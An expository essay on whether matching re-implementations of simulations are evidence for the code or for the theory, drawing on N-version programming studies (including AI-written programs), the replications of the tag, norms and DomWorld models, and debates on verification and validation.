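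Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared mistakes came from flaws in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

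Algirdas Avizienis, an originator of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was a small class project with inadequate testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that nobody had shown this. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a process close to the one their critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent.

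Another objection matters more for simulations. Mark Joseph, one of Avizienis's former students, complained that Knight and Leveson counted programs as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable answer has still failed. That is fair for an aircraft, but two simulations that give different wrong answers will disagree, so their authors will know that something is wrong. The figure of 1,255 may therefore overstate how often agreement would have misled anyone. However, Knight and Leveson reported that voting separately on each of the 241 true-or-false values in the output made no difference to the results. This suggests that programs that failed together usually had at least some of the same values wrong.

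Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and did not claim that extra programs were useless. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three. Butler and Finelli were more pessimistic about systems that need the highest reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures at that level, and that the other arguments for the assumption were too weak to make it an axiom.

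Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. The systems produced 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs used different languages and both failed at least once, in 81 the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

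The most common mistake was again geometrical. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure angles. Combining programs still reduced failures, as it had in 1986. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times.

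Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five AI-written programs raised the proportion of problems solved correctly from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Programs from different AI models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but still far more than they would by chance.

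Suppose the two programs in the worked example can share mistakes. Each is still faulty with a probability of 0.2, but both are faulty with a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.04, and two faulty programs now agree half the time because they often contain the same mistake. Agreement then raises the chance that program 1 is correct from 0.8 to about 0.928, instead of to 0.985. It is still good evidence about the code, but the chance that program 1 is faulty despite the match is now about 7 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

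In Shape of Code, Derek Jones notes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing the same mistakes in different implementations, but he knew of no published study that had tested this. In an exchange with other safety engineers in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) predicted that mistakes in turning specifications into code would become a much smaller problem as AI systems improved. Mistakes in the specification would remain. A simulation's specification is its conceptual model, so every correct re-implementation must contain any false assumption in that model.

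### Theories that claim only that certain rules are enough

The argument fails for theories that claim only that a set of rules produces a certain output, for example that certain rules are enough to form a flock without a leader. If the rules did not produce flocks, two correct programs would not show any, so flocks in both are good evidence for the claim.

Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, made this kind of claim central to social simulation. Epstein's motto was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." The aim was to explain large-scale social patterns by showing how individuals following simple local rules could produce them. A set of rules has "generative sufficiency" if it can produce the pattern.

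Epstein also argued that every run of a program is a deduction. The program and its starting values are the premises, and the output follows from them. This is true even of programs that use random numbers, because computers generate those numbers by fixed rules. A program with a mistake is also a valid deduction, though from premises that its author did not intend. Re-implementing a simulation therefore resembles asking a second mathematician to work through a proof, who may find a slip in the reasoning, but a valid proof can still start from false premises.

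Many theories claim more than that their rules can produce a pattern. The motto means only that rules which fail to produce a pattern cannot explain it. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein again rejected the reading that any rules which produce a pattern must explain it. He gives the example of a short mathematical procedure that draws a convincing black spleenwort fern. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, and then returns to the tip. Real ferns don't grow that way, even though any number of programmers could run the procedure and get the same picture.

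Epstein calls a set of rules that produces the pattern a candidate explanation. There may be several candidates, and choosing between them requires more evidence about individual behaviour, perhaps from a psychology laboratory. In a 2023 essay, Epstein recommends searching for rival candidates by starting from the pattern and using a computer to evolve many sets of rules that produce it.

In the worked example, rival candidates would raise the chance that a correct program fits the data if the theory is false. If that chance were 0.9 instead of 0.3, a fit would be equally likely whether the theory was true or false. The theory's probability would stay at 0.5 after the fit, and agreement between programs would not change it either.

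Agreement can be more useful when rules fail to produce a pattern. Epstein and colleagues simulated the Anasazi people of Long House Valley in Arizona, who left the valley around 1300. They placed simulated households in a detailed reconstruction of the valley and gave them rules that depended only on environmental conditions. The simulated population fell sharply around 1300 but did not disappear. One interpretation is that the valley could still have supported some people, who left partly for social or cultural reasons. This depends on the program being correct, since a coding error could also have kept the simulated households in place. A matching re-implementation would make such an error less likely and so strengthen the case against a purely environmental explanation, though the evidence against that explanation would still come from archaeology.

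### What researchers learn by re-implementing a model

Wilensky and Rand argue that replication helps with validation as well as verification. Someone who reprograms a model has to turn each of its concepts into code, which means thinking about what the concept represents. A political scientist who rebuilds the ethnocentrism model, for example, has to consider how its agents' behaviour corresponds to real ethnocentric practices. If the new program gives different results from the old one, researchers can also ask which results are closer to real-world data.

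Their own experience supports part of this. They asked whether people act in a fixed order, and they also noticed that in the model all births in a time step happen before any deaths, whereas real births and deaths are mixed together. Both points concern how the model relates to the world, and a reader of the published results could easily have missed them.

But Wilensky and Rand raised the question about a fixed order because the two programs disagreed. If Wilensky's first version had matched the original, they would have had much less reason to examine the order in which agents acted. The insight came from re-implementing the model and explaining a mismatch, and it would have been just as valuable if the programs had never matched.

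The benefit also depends on who does the work. Wilensky and Rand assume that most people who replicate a model are researchers who are interested in the phenomenon and do more than follow instructions. A hired programmer might translate the description faithfully and obtain a perfect match without asking whether it made sense. That match would check the code just as well, but nobody would have re-examined the assumptions. A researcher could also question the assumptions without writing a program, although writing one makes it harder to skip the awkward details.

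In *A Guide to Re-Implementing Agent-based Models*, Gürcan, Szczepanska and Antosz (2024) go further than Wilensky and Rand and call replication an "external model validation method". They argue that it helps validate a model's "causal consistency", because a causal mechanism should have the same effects whatever software the modeller uses. Their example is HUMAT, a model of how people form attitudes. Its agents weigh their own needs and values against their wish to be among like-minded people. When these conflict, an agent either asks a persuasive contact for advice or tries to win over a gullible one.

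If a result disappears in new software, the original result may have come from a hidden feature of the old software rather than the mechanism the modeller had in mind. Re-implementation can therefore correct a claim about which mechanism produces the result in the model, but it cannot show that the same mechanism operates in people.

Gürcan and colleagues describe a test that most modellers would call verification. They needed a Python version of HUMAT to combine with a model of urban freight transport. They studied the original NetLogo program as well as the published descriptions, which made their version less independent. To test it, they copied the complete starting state of the NetLogo model into the Python one and checked the agents' values automatically at every time step, gradually adding more agents and randomness. During this procedure, they did not compare either program with data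 on real people's attitudes.

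## Three reproduced models whose theories came into doubt

Researchers sometimes re-implement a model, reproduce its published results and only then find reason to doubt the conclusion drawn from them. This happened with models of cooperation, social norms and primate dominance. The doubtful conclusion was about how the model worked in the cooperation case, what results the model produced in the norms case, and what happens in the real world in the primate case. In each case, the doubts arose when researchers changed the model or compared its assumptions with facts about real animals.

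### Helping others with similar tags

Helping others uses up the helper's own resources, so evolutionary theorists have to explain why individuals do it. A common explanation is reciprocity, in which individuals help those who have helped them or who have a reputation for helping. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) proposed an explanation that requires neither memory nor reputation. Their agents help others whose tags are similar to their own. A tag is a number that represents some arbitrary visible trait, such as an accent or a style of hat.

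Each of the 100 agents has a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of zero or more. Both start at random values. Every generation then has four steps:

1. Each agent meets a fixed number of others, chosen at random. These meetings are called pairings, and in the standard version each agent has three.
2. In each pairing, the agent donates if the difference between the two tags is less than or equal to its own tolerance. A donation costs the donor 0.1 points and gives the recipient 1 point.
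3. The program compares each agent's score with that of another agent chosen at random. The one with the higher score gets an offspring, which inherits its tag and tolerance.
4. Each offspring has a 10 percent chance of receiving a new random tag and a 10 percent chance of a small change in tolerance. The program resets any negative tolerance to zero.

Over thirty runs of 30,000 generations each, agents donated in 73.6 percent of pairings. Riolo and colleagues attributed this to the rise and fall of groups. By chance, a few agents with similar tags and low tolerances help one another, and their offspring spread until about 75 to 80 percent of the population are within each other's tolerance. Then a mutant appears whose tag is close enough to attract donations but whose tolerance is too low for it to return them. Its offspring help one another because they share a tag, and they become the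 next dominant group. Riolo and colleagues concluded that "donating to others who have sufficiently similar heritable tags" can establish cooperation without reciprocity.

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, re-implemented the model twice. The table gives the percentage of pairings in which agents donated.

| Pairings | Original program | First new program | Second new program | New program with a different rule for ties |
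|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| 6 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

With three or more pairings, all the programs agreed closely, so checking only the headline figure of 73.6 percent would have shown a match. With two pairings, the new programs agreed with each other but produced ten times as many donations as the original. The results also differed when donors lost more points per donation. At 0.5 points, the first new program gave 45.9 percent and the original 24.7 percent. Since two independent programs differed from the original in the same way, the most likely cause was something missing from the published description.

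The missing detail was in step 3. The description gave the offspring to the agent with the higher score but did not specify what happened in a tie. The new programs broke ties at random. Edmonds and Hales also tried letting the agent whose turn it was win every tie, and letting its randomly chosen opponent win. The results closely matched the published tables when ties went to the agent whose turn it was. The largest remaining gap was 1.5 percentage points, with the cost parameter set to 0.5.

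Riolo and colleagues had already found that reproduction rules could matter this much. In one variation, the probability that an agent copied a more successful one depended on how much better the other had done. With a single pairing, the donation rate was then 49 percent instead of 2 percent.

### Tests of the tag explanation

Edmonds and Hales now had a program that reproduced the published results, but this did not show that agents cooperated because their tags were similar, so they changed the model to test that explanation.

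In one test, agents donated only if the difference between the tags was strictly less than their tolerance. If similarity explained cooperation, excluding cases where the difference exactly equaled the tolerance should hardly have mattered. But the donation rate fell to 0.0 percent for every number of pairings and every cost that Edmonds and Hales tried.

Offspring usually inherit their parent's exact tag, so the population soon contains many agents with identical tags, which Edmonds and Hales called clones. Under the original rule, even an agent with zero tolerance has to donate to its clones, because the difference between their tags is zero, which equals its tolerance. Under the stricter rule, an agent with zero tolerance never donates. Such agents receive help without giving any, and they took over the population.

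Riolo and colleagues had themselves reported figures suggesting that clones were important. When a group first became dominant, an average of 79 percent of its members had exactly the same tag, and ten generations later 97 percent did. They acknowledged that common descent strongly influenced cooperation, but in their conclusion they still referred to similar tags.

In another test, Edmonds and Hales fixed every agent's tolerance at zero, so that agents could donate only to clones. When a coin toss settled ties, the donation rate with three pairings was 75.3 percent, slightly higher than when tolerance could vary. They also found almost no donations between agents with different tags in the normal model.

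They then added a little random noise to each offspring's tag, so that parents and offspring were still very similar but no longer identical. If similarity were enough, cooperation should have survived, but donations fell to 4.0 percent.

| Percentage of pairings with a donation (three pairings per agent) | Coin toss settles ties | Agent whose turn it is wins ties (matches the original) | Random opponent wins ties |
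|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Tolerance fixed at zero | 75.3 | 0.0 | 75.4 |
| Slight noise in copying tags | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The middle column complicates the argument because agents with zero tolerance made almost no donations under the tie rule that matches the original program. All the agents start with different tags, so with zero tolerance nobody donates and every score is tied at zero. If the agent whose turn it is wins every tie, each agent replaces itself and no clones appear. If a coin toss decides ties, some agents leave two offspring by luck, and these clones begin to help each other.

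Tolerance therefore did matter in the version Riolo and colleagues published. Tolerances averaged about 0.5 at the start, so agents donated in about 67 percent of the first pairings, often to others with quite different tags. As a result, some agents scored higher than others and left more than one identical offspring. The noise test is better evidence against the original explanation because it gave a similar result under all three tie rules.

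Edmonds and Hales replaced the original conclusion with a narrower one. They argued that "compulsory donation to others who have identical heritable tags" can establish cooperation without reciprocity if a group of clones can copy itself exactly. Under the original tie rule, something must also produce the first clones.

Matching the published tables was still useful because, as Edmonds and Hales wrote, having two aligned programs let them criticise the original with confidence. When donations disappeared, a defender of the original could no longer easily blame a programming error. Edmonds (2005) later argued in *Computational simulation as theoretical experiment* that a simulation is meaningless without an interpretation.

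### The dispute over agents that never donate

Roberts and Sherratt (2002) made a similar criticism in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, a year before Edmonds and Hales published their results. They re-implemented the model and let tolerance fall very slightly below zero, so that an agent did not have to donate even to its clones. The donation rate dropped from 73.6 to 1.48 percent. Roberts and Sherratt concluded that Riolo and colleagues had built cooperation into the model as a rule, and so could not infer it from the results.

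Riolo and colleagues reproduced this finding but rejected the conclusion. In their published reply, they argued that mutation in Roberts and Sherratt's version was strongly biased towards agents that never donate. With less bias, cooperation could still emerge, depending on the number of pairings, the cost of donating and other factors. They reported that it also emerged when a separate inherited switch determined whether an agent could donate. They denied having built cooperation into their own model, pointing out that donations were rare in it when there were few pairings or the cost was high.

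This last point is only partly convincing. Donations were rare with one pairing under every tie rule, but the low figure for two pairings depended on the unstated tie rule. Also, a rule that forces clones to help each other could be necessary for cooperation without guaranteeing it.

Riolo and colleagues' reply gave no donation rates for the version with a switch. A re-implementation published in 2013 did, and the results were less favourable. With the original settings, donations fell to 1.6 percent if mutation could turn the switch back on, and to zero if it could not. With other settings, the highest rate reported for the reversible switch was 19.4 percent, when agents met only their immediate neighbours and had ten pairings each. So tags can support some cooperation even when agents are free to refuse, but in these tests donation rates were far below the level that made the original model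 famous.

### Norms that lasted only a hundred generations

In 1986 Axelrod published two models of how a group might enforce a norm against selfish behaviour. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) re-implemented both in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

In the simpler one, the norms model, each of 20 agents has a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. When an agent gets an opportunity to defect, it does so if its boldness exceeds the probability that any given other agent will see it. Defecting earns the agent 3 points and takes 1 from everyone else. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After four rounds, the most successful agents leave two offspring, the least successful leave none and the rest leave one.

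Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but he still concluded that the norm would usually collapse, because punishing others leaves the punisher worse off. Galan and Izquierdo ran their version 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm collapsed in almost every run, as Axelrod had concluded it would.

Axelrod's other model adds a metanorm, which requires agents to punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. This punishment lowers the scores of the punisher and the punished agent by the same amounts as punishment for defecting does. The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms could prevent defections if the initial conditions were favourable enough.

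The new program gave the same result as Axelrod's after 100 generations, when the norm had taken hold in almost every run. If Galan and Izquierdo had stopped there, they would have reported a successful replication. But when they let the runs continue, the norm usually collapsed. The rules produce the published result for as long as Axelrod ran them, but his broader claim about the model's output, that metanorms can prevent defections, does not hold in longer runs.

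The norm's success helps cause its collapse. When agents are very timid, they defect only if almost nobody can see them. An agent that sees such a defection can ignore it with little risk, because others are unlikely to notice that it failed to punish. Vengefulness therefore no longer gives agents an advantage, and it may drift downwards by chance. Once it is low enough, bold agents do well and the norm breaks down.

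Galan and Izquierdo also showed mathematically that the model's long-run behavior does not depend on its initial conditions, because mutation can take the model from any combination of strategies to any other in a single generation.

They then changed other features of the model, with these results:

- **Mutation:** when they cut the mutation rate to a tenth of Axelrod's, the norm collapsed much sooner and seldom recovered.
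- **Metanorm payoffs:** when they divided the costs of enforcing the metanorm by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered these costs more realistic. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.
- **Temptation:** when they raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm took hold in almost all runs. Agents then defected often enough for others to catch those who failed to punish.
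- **Reproduction:** they tried three other ways of favouring successful agents, and the results varied widely. When the program repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the better one, the norm soon collapsed, and it was almost always absent in the long run.

It is less clear what Axelrod's own program would have done over a million generations. He had not fully specified how it kept the population at 20, and his description was ambiguous about what happened when all agents had equal scores. In that case, Galan and Izquierdo copied every agent twice and removed half of the copies at random. They acknowledged that a different choice could significantly change the long-term results. Hardly anyone defects while the norm holds, so scores are often equal and this choice could affect how long the norm survives.

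Galan and Izquierdo noted that the model does not specify how much real time a generation represents, in reply to another possible objection, that no real society keeps the same rules for a million generations. Short runs cannot show whether metanorms can sustain a norm or merely delay its collapse. The objection also matters little for the versions in which the norm collapsed quickly.

Galan and Izquierdo did not consider their paper a criticism of Axelrod, since nobody had enough computing power for such an analysis in 1986.

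### Dominance among primates

The third case is DomWorld, a model of primate social life that Charlotte Hemelrijk developed from earlier work by Paulien Hogeweg. In species that primatologists call despotic, such as rhesus macaques, subordinates hardly ever fight back. In species they call egalitarian, such as Tonkean macaques, fights are more frequent but milder, and the victim often retaliates.

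Hemelrijk's theory was that a difference in the intensity of aggression could explain the contrast. The simulated animals wander about, move closer when they stray too far from the others, and may fight when they come too close. Each has a dominance value D, which determines its chances. In a fight between animals 1 and 2:

Chance that animal 1 wins = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Change in D₁ = (w − D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)) × intensity of aggression

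Here w is 1 if animal 1 wins and 0 if it loses, and D₂ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Unexpected results change the values most. Females start with a dominance value of 8 and males with 16, so a female has a one-in-three chance of beating a male. If the intensity is 1, a win raises her value by about 0.67, while a defeat lowers it by about 0.33.

The dominance values spread out when aggression was intense, which Hemelrijk interpreted as a despotic society, but hardly changed when it was mild. Dominant animals also tended to end up in the middle of the group, as in some real troops, even though no rule in the model directed them there.

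Hemelrijk used the model to explain why males in some species give females priority access to food when the females have genital swellings, a sign of fertility. Other researchers thought the males were exchanging food for mating opportunities. In DomWorld, males approach attractive females more often, which leads to more fights. If aggression is intense, some females win enough of them to outrank some males, who then defer to them.

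Hemelrijk's program was not publicly available. According to Joanna Bryson's web page *Analysis and Replication of Hemelrijk's DomWorld*, several students at the University of Bath tried to rebuild it from the published papers, but none got quite the same behaviour. Hagen Lehmann, a doctoral student, eventually found what was missing. *Tolerance and Sexual Attraction in Despotic Societies*, by Lehmann, Wang and Bryson, then reported results with the same structure as Hemelrijk's.

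At that stage, Lehmann and colleagues thought the model seemed a good analogue for macaque behaviour. But they doubted that the rules for winning and losing fights were realistic, so they listed observations of real animals that would support or overturn those rules. In *Agent-based modelling as scientific method* (2007), Bryson, Ando and Lehmann compared a revised list with published research on macaques, helped by the primatologist Bernard Thierry.

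Bryson and colleagues found that surprise victories, which drive the changes of rank in DomWorld, are extremely rare in despotic macaques. Fights almost always consist of a dominant animal attacking a subordinate. The researchers had wanted to know whether an unexpected victory changes an animal's rank more than an expected one, but there were too few unexpected victories for a meaningful comparison. The ranks of adult macaques also seldom change, except gradually as animals age or when newcomers arrive, whereas ranks in the despotic version of DomWorld fluctuate constantly.

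Females with genital swellings posed another problem for the model. In the re-implemented version, females took part in many more fights when males found them attractive, whether aggression was intense or mild. Real Tonkean females fought no more than usual while they had swellings, and perhaps slightly less. Among Japanese macaques, a despotic species, violence between males and females did increase in the breeding season, but the females do not have genital swellings, and the researchers had not measured hormones to find out when each was fertile. Research on primates also showed that a female's standing in the group does not really change while she is attractive to males, and that males later treat her as they did before. DomWorld does not explain why a female who had risen in rank would return to exactly her old position.

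Bryson's web page traces the model's results to the assumptions that any animal always has some chance of beating any other and that such upsets frequently change the ranking. Bryson argues that neither assumption is true of many, perhaps most, social primates. In most primate species, for example, a female's rank depends on her mother's rank and her birth order among her sisters.

The theory may still hold for some species. Bryson and colleagues noted that Hemelrijk was an expert on chimpanzees and had not built the model specifically for macaques, although she had proposed it as a general explanation for primates. They suggested that it might better suit species with less stable ranks, such as free-ranging baboons, among whom male ranks can change as often as once a month.

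Part of the model also worked without the disputed assumptions. Bryson and colleagues gave 20 simulated animals ranks that fights could not change, and dominant animals still gathered in the middle. This happened only when losers fled and winners moved towards them. Bryson and colleagues suggested that these encounters might represent displacement, a common behaviour in which a dominant macaque approaches a subordinate and takes its place without a fight.

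### Hemelrijk's response

Puga-Gonzalez, Hildenbrandt and Hemelrijk (2009) answered the criticism about unstable ranks in *Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model*, which presented GrooFiWorld, an extension of DomWorld in which animals also groom each other. They pointed out that real hierarchies are not entirely stable either, and cited evidence from many species, including primates, that winning makes further wins more likely and losing makes further losses more likely. They reported that the hierarchy in GrooFiWorld was stable, and that the model produced similar social patterns when they kept ranks fixed.

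Puga-Gonzalez and colleagues also offered positive evidence. When they changed only the intensity of aggression in the model, patterns of grooming and reconciliation shifted from those of egalitarian macaques to those of despotic ones. The model made 13 further predictions about how the two kinds of society differ, but they could find relevant data for only four.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about unstable ranks, at least for the patterns in GrooFiWorld. But if those patterns appear even when ranks are fixed, changes of rank cannot be their cause. The new model also keeps the old formula for fights, so a female would still win a third of her first fights with males. And finding the grooming patterns without changes of rank does not support DomWorld's explanation of why males defer to females with swellings, because that explanation requires females to rise in rank.

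Even the result that survived Bryson's test, that dominant animals end up in the middle of the group, may not show what real primates do. *The EMO-Model*, a later simulation of primate emotions and behaviour, points out that real primates also avoid aggressors and keep watch on them. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, a similar arrangement emerged when individuals differed in how they fled, how they avoided others or how fast they moved. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to watch how subordinate monkeys behave when a dominant one approaches.

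## Whether the program can be tested apart from the theory

When Edmonds and Hales traced the tag model's results to its rules, they relied on two matching programs to rule out a coding mistake. The worked example with Bayes' theorem used separate probabilities that the program and the theory were correct. Both arguments assume that a scientist can check the code first and judge the theory afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible for large simulations, and some think scientists should not insist on it.

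### How two errors can cancel

Modellers want to check the program separately because an error in the calculation can hide an error in the theory. In an invented example, a quantity x starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its current size. If x′ is its rate of change, then:

x′ = −x

After one unit of time, x has fallen to 0.368. A scientist who does not know the true rate has a theory that makes it too slow:

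x′ = −0.9x

The exact solution of this equation at time 1 is 0.407, about 10 percent above the true value, so an accurate calculation would count against the theory. But the scientist uses Euler's method, which divides time into steps and treats the rate of change as constant within each one. A step of length h multiplies x by 1 − 0.9h, so with steps of 0.2 the program multiplies x by 0.82 five times and gets 0.371, within 1 percent of the true value.

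| Length of step | x at time 1, wrong theory (x′ = −0.9x) | x at time 1, correct theory (x′ = −x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.371 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | 0.389 | 0.349 |
| 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.366 |
| Exact solution | 0.407 | 0.368 |

The decline of x slows even within a step, but Euler's method holds the rate constant until the next step, so x falls too far. The wrong theory makes x fall too little, and with steps of 0.2 the two errors almost cancel. A scientist who used this step size to compare both theories with the observed value of 0.368 would choose the wrong one.

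A second team could write its own program for the wrong theory, use the same step and also get 0.371. The two programs would agree with each other and fit the data. Observing x at other times would hardly help detect the error, because the true process multiplies x by 0.819 every 0.2 units of time and the programs multiply it by 0.82. But if either team shortened its step to 0.01, the result would rise to 0.405 and reveal that the theory is wrong.

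Modellers can bring this about by tuning, which means adjusting a model's settings until the output fits the data. Suppose the first team treats the rate as unknown and adjusts it until a program with steps of 0.2 gives 0.368. The team will settle on a rate of 0.906. A team that does the same with steps of 0.01 will settle on 0.995. Their outputs match each other and the data, although their estimates of the rate differ. The outputs no longer match when the teams apply their models to a new case, such as one in which the process runs twice as fast. The true value at time 1 is then 0.135. After doubling their rates, the team with short steps gets 0.134 and the team with long steps gets 0.105.

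### The Duhem problem

The example is a case of the Duhem problem, named after the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem. Scientists cannot test a hypothesis by itself, because they also have to assume other things, for instance that their instruments work. If the test fails, they know that something is wrong, but not whether it is the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions. Jebeile and Ardourel point out in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* that a simulation adds assumptions about the method of calculation. They stress that success is also hard to interpret, since a model may fit the data only because its errors cancel.

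The standard remedy is verification followed by validation. Jebeile and Ardourel divide verification into code verification, which checks the program for mistakes, and solution verification, which estimates how far the output is from the exact solution of the model's equations. In the example, the program passes code verification because it correctly multiplies x by 0.82 five times. It fails solution verification because its output, 0.371, is a poor approximation to the exact solution, 0.407.

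A matching re-implementation is evidence that the code implements the numerical method correctly. It provides little evidence about the size of the numerical error if both teams use the same method and step size, so verification may be incomplete even when two bug-free programs agree.

### The case for verifying first

In *Reconstructing Reality* (2015), the philosopher Margaret Morrison argues that verification must come before validation. Otherwise, Morrison warns, a simulation may give "the right answer for the wrong reason". Morrison accepts that the mathematical and empirical sides of the procedure are not completely independent, and does not claim that it is foolproof. But verification has well-developed techniques for particular kinds of error, and these depend on following that order.

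Some of these techniques need no data. Jebeile and Ardourel, who side with Morrison on this, describe two properties that mathematicians look for in a method of calculation. A method is consistent if the error it makes in one step vanishes as the steps shrink, and stable if its results stay within fixed bounds. A theorem guarantees that linear methods of a common type approach the exact solution as the steps shrink if they have both properties. Euler's method has both here, so the scientist could know in advance, without observing x, that shorter steps would lead towards 0.407.

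For harder equations, nobody may know an exact solution to compare with. Testers can then use the method of manufactured solutions, in which they choose a solution first and alter the equation to fit it. For the equation x′ = −0.9x, a tester might choose x = t², where t is time. This does not satisfy the original equation, but it satisfies one with extra terms:

x′ = −0.9x + 2t + 0.9t²

If x starts at 0, the correct value at time 1 is exactly 1. Euler's method gives 0.860 with steps of 0.2, 0.932 with steps of 0.1 and 0.993 with steps of 0.01. The tester learns from this that steps of 0.2 are too long, whether or not 0.9 is the true rate.

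In a case this simple, the code can be tested apart from the theory, and the argument that agreement supports only the code holds as it stands. Morrison's position also implies that agreement is a rather weak form of verification. A single team that shortened its step would learn more about the numerical error than two teams that compared their results at a step of 0.2.

### Winsberg's objection

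The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whose examples include climate science, cosmology and fluid dynamics, denies that scientists can usually test the program separately from the theory. In *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation* (2010), Winsberg argues that when a model is complex and nonlinear, scientists can rarely give a strong mathematical argument that the output is close to the exact solution. Instead, they check that the program reproduces known solutions in simple cases, fits observations, and responds sensibly when they change a setting. Winsberg writes that "simulation results are sanctioned all at once", since these checks together can justify trust in the simulation as a whole without justifying trust in the calculation alone.

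Winsberg also appeals to how scientists build climate models. They start with equations from established physics, turn them into a program and compare its output with data. If the fit is poor, they change the equations or the method of calculation, guided partly by physical intuition, and try again. After many rounds, these comparisons have influenced both the equations and the method.

Claus Beisbart replied in 2019 that this history does not matter, and that scientists may go through as many rounds as they like if they can verify and validate the final version from scratch. He added that Winsberg had overlooked the method of manufactured solutions. Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, agrees that a model's history proves nothing by itself, but points out that Beisbart's reply works only if scientists can verify the final version independently.

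Johannes Lenhard, another philosopher, has a different reason for thinking that they do not. Many simulations have adjustable settings that need values before the program can run. Scientists often choose these values by comparing the output with data, so some validation takes place before verification can begin. Jebeile and Ardourel answer that scientists can still separate the two once the values are fixed. For example, the team that tuned its rate to 0.906 could keep that rate and halve the step, which would change its answer from 0.368 to 0.387. This would reveal the numerical error, even though the team had used data to choose the rate.

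That answer is convincing when halving the step takes little extra computing time. For a climate model that already uses all the available computing time, halving the step may be impossible, and even the shortest step that can be run may be too long to bring the result close to the exact solution.

Kadowaki examines the mathematical tools in more detail and finds them too weak for the hardest cases. Scientists could try to prove that the error stays small for every starting condition and setting of interest, but such proofs exist only for very simple problems. They could instead check a sample of runs and generalise, but the sample would have to be representative, and the runs with known exact solutions are usually the simplest.

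Manufactured solutions enlarge the sample, but in its usual form the method requires smooth solutions, so it has trouble with shock waves and sudden cut-offs, which are often the reason for running a simulation. One extension can handle some jumps, but testers have to know where the jumps are and fit the grid of calculation points to them. In a turbulent fluid, the boundaries between regions are too intricate for that. Kadowaki does not claim that a better method is impossible.

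If Winsberg is right, it is misleading to say that agreement between two complex programs supports the code, because nobody can tell how much of the agreement is due to the code. But that does not make the agreement evidence for the theory. Two climate programs that scientists have tuned to the same temperature records may agree because of the records, but then the support comes from the records rather than from the agreement, as it does when scientists debug a program against data.

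Agreement between two programs makes a later comparison with data more trustworthy, but Winsberg's view does weaken this benefit. If the programs share a numerical error that nobody can measure, their agreement does less to make that comparison trustworthy.

### Proving that a program is correct

Jebeile and Ardourel think that Winsberg underestimates formal methods, which use logic to prove that a program has some property for all possible inputs. Astrée, a tool based on these methods, proved that the Airbus A340's 132,000-line main flight-control program contained no run-time errors, such as division by zero. These proofs involve no comparison with data, so they belong entirely to verification.

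Baugh and Altuntas's main example is ADCIRC, a nonlinear model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study flooding from hurricanes. It divides the sea and coast into a mesh of more than 1.2 million triangles. They used a program called Alloy to check properties of such meshes. In under a minute, Alloy searched all cases up to a set size and found no mesh whose parts were joined at only a single point.

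Kadowaki objects that a sound mesh does not guarantee an accurate solution to the equations on that mesh. The Euler example supports this. Even if a logician proved that the program always multiplies x by 0.82 five times, its answer would still be 0.036 below the exact solution. ADCIRC therefore shows that formal methods can verify part of a complex simulation, but not that they can separate all numerical error from errors in the theory.

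Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that whether a program can be tested apart from the theory varies by field, and that formal methods are most common where safety is at stake. Winsberg has since conceded that separate verification and validation more or less works in some areas of engineering, such as simulations that help assure the safety of nuclear weapons stockpiles.

They also cite a survey of 283 people who work with simulations, of whom 21.2 percent used formal methods and 35.8 percent used systematic trial and error. Respondents had verified 13.8 percent of their agent-based models formally and 38.7 percent by visual inspection. Kadowaki notes that the survey relied on self-reports and did not distinguish methods that verify a solution from supporting tools like Alloy. The survey still suggests that a matching re-implementation would improve on the checks that many agent-based models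 receive.

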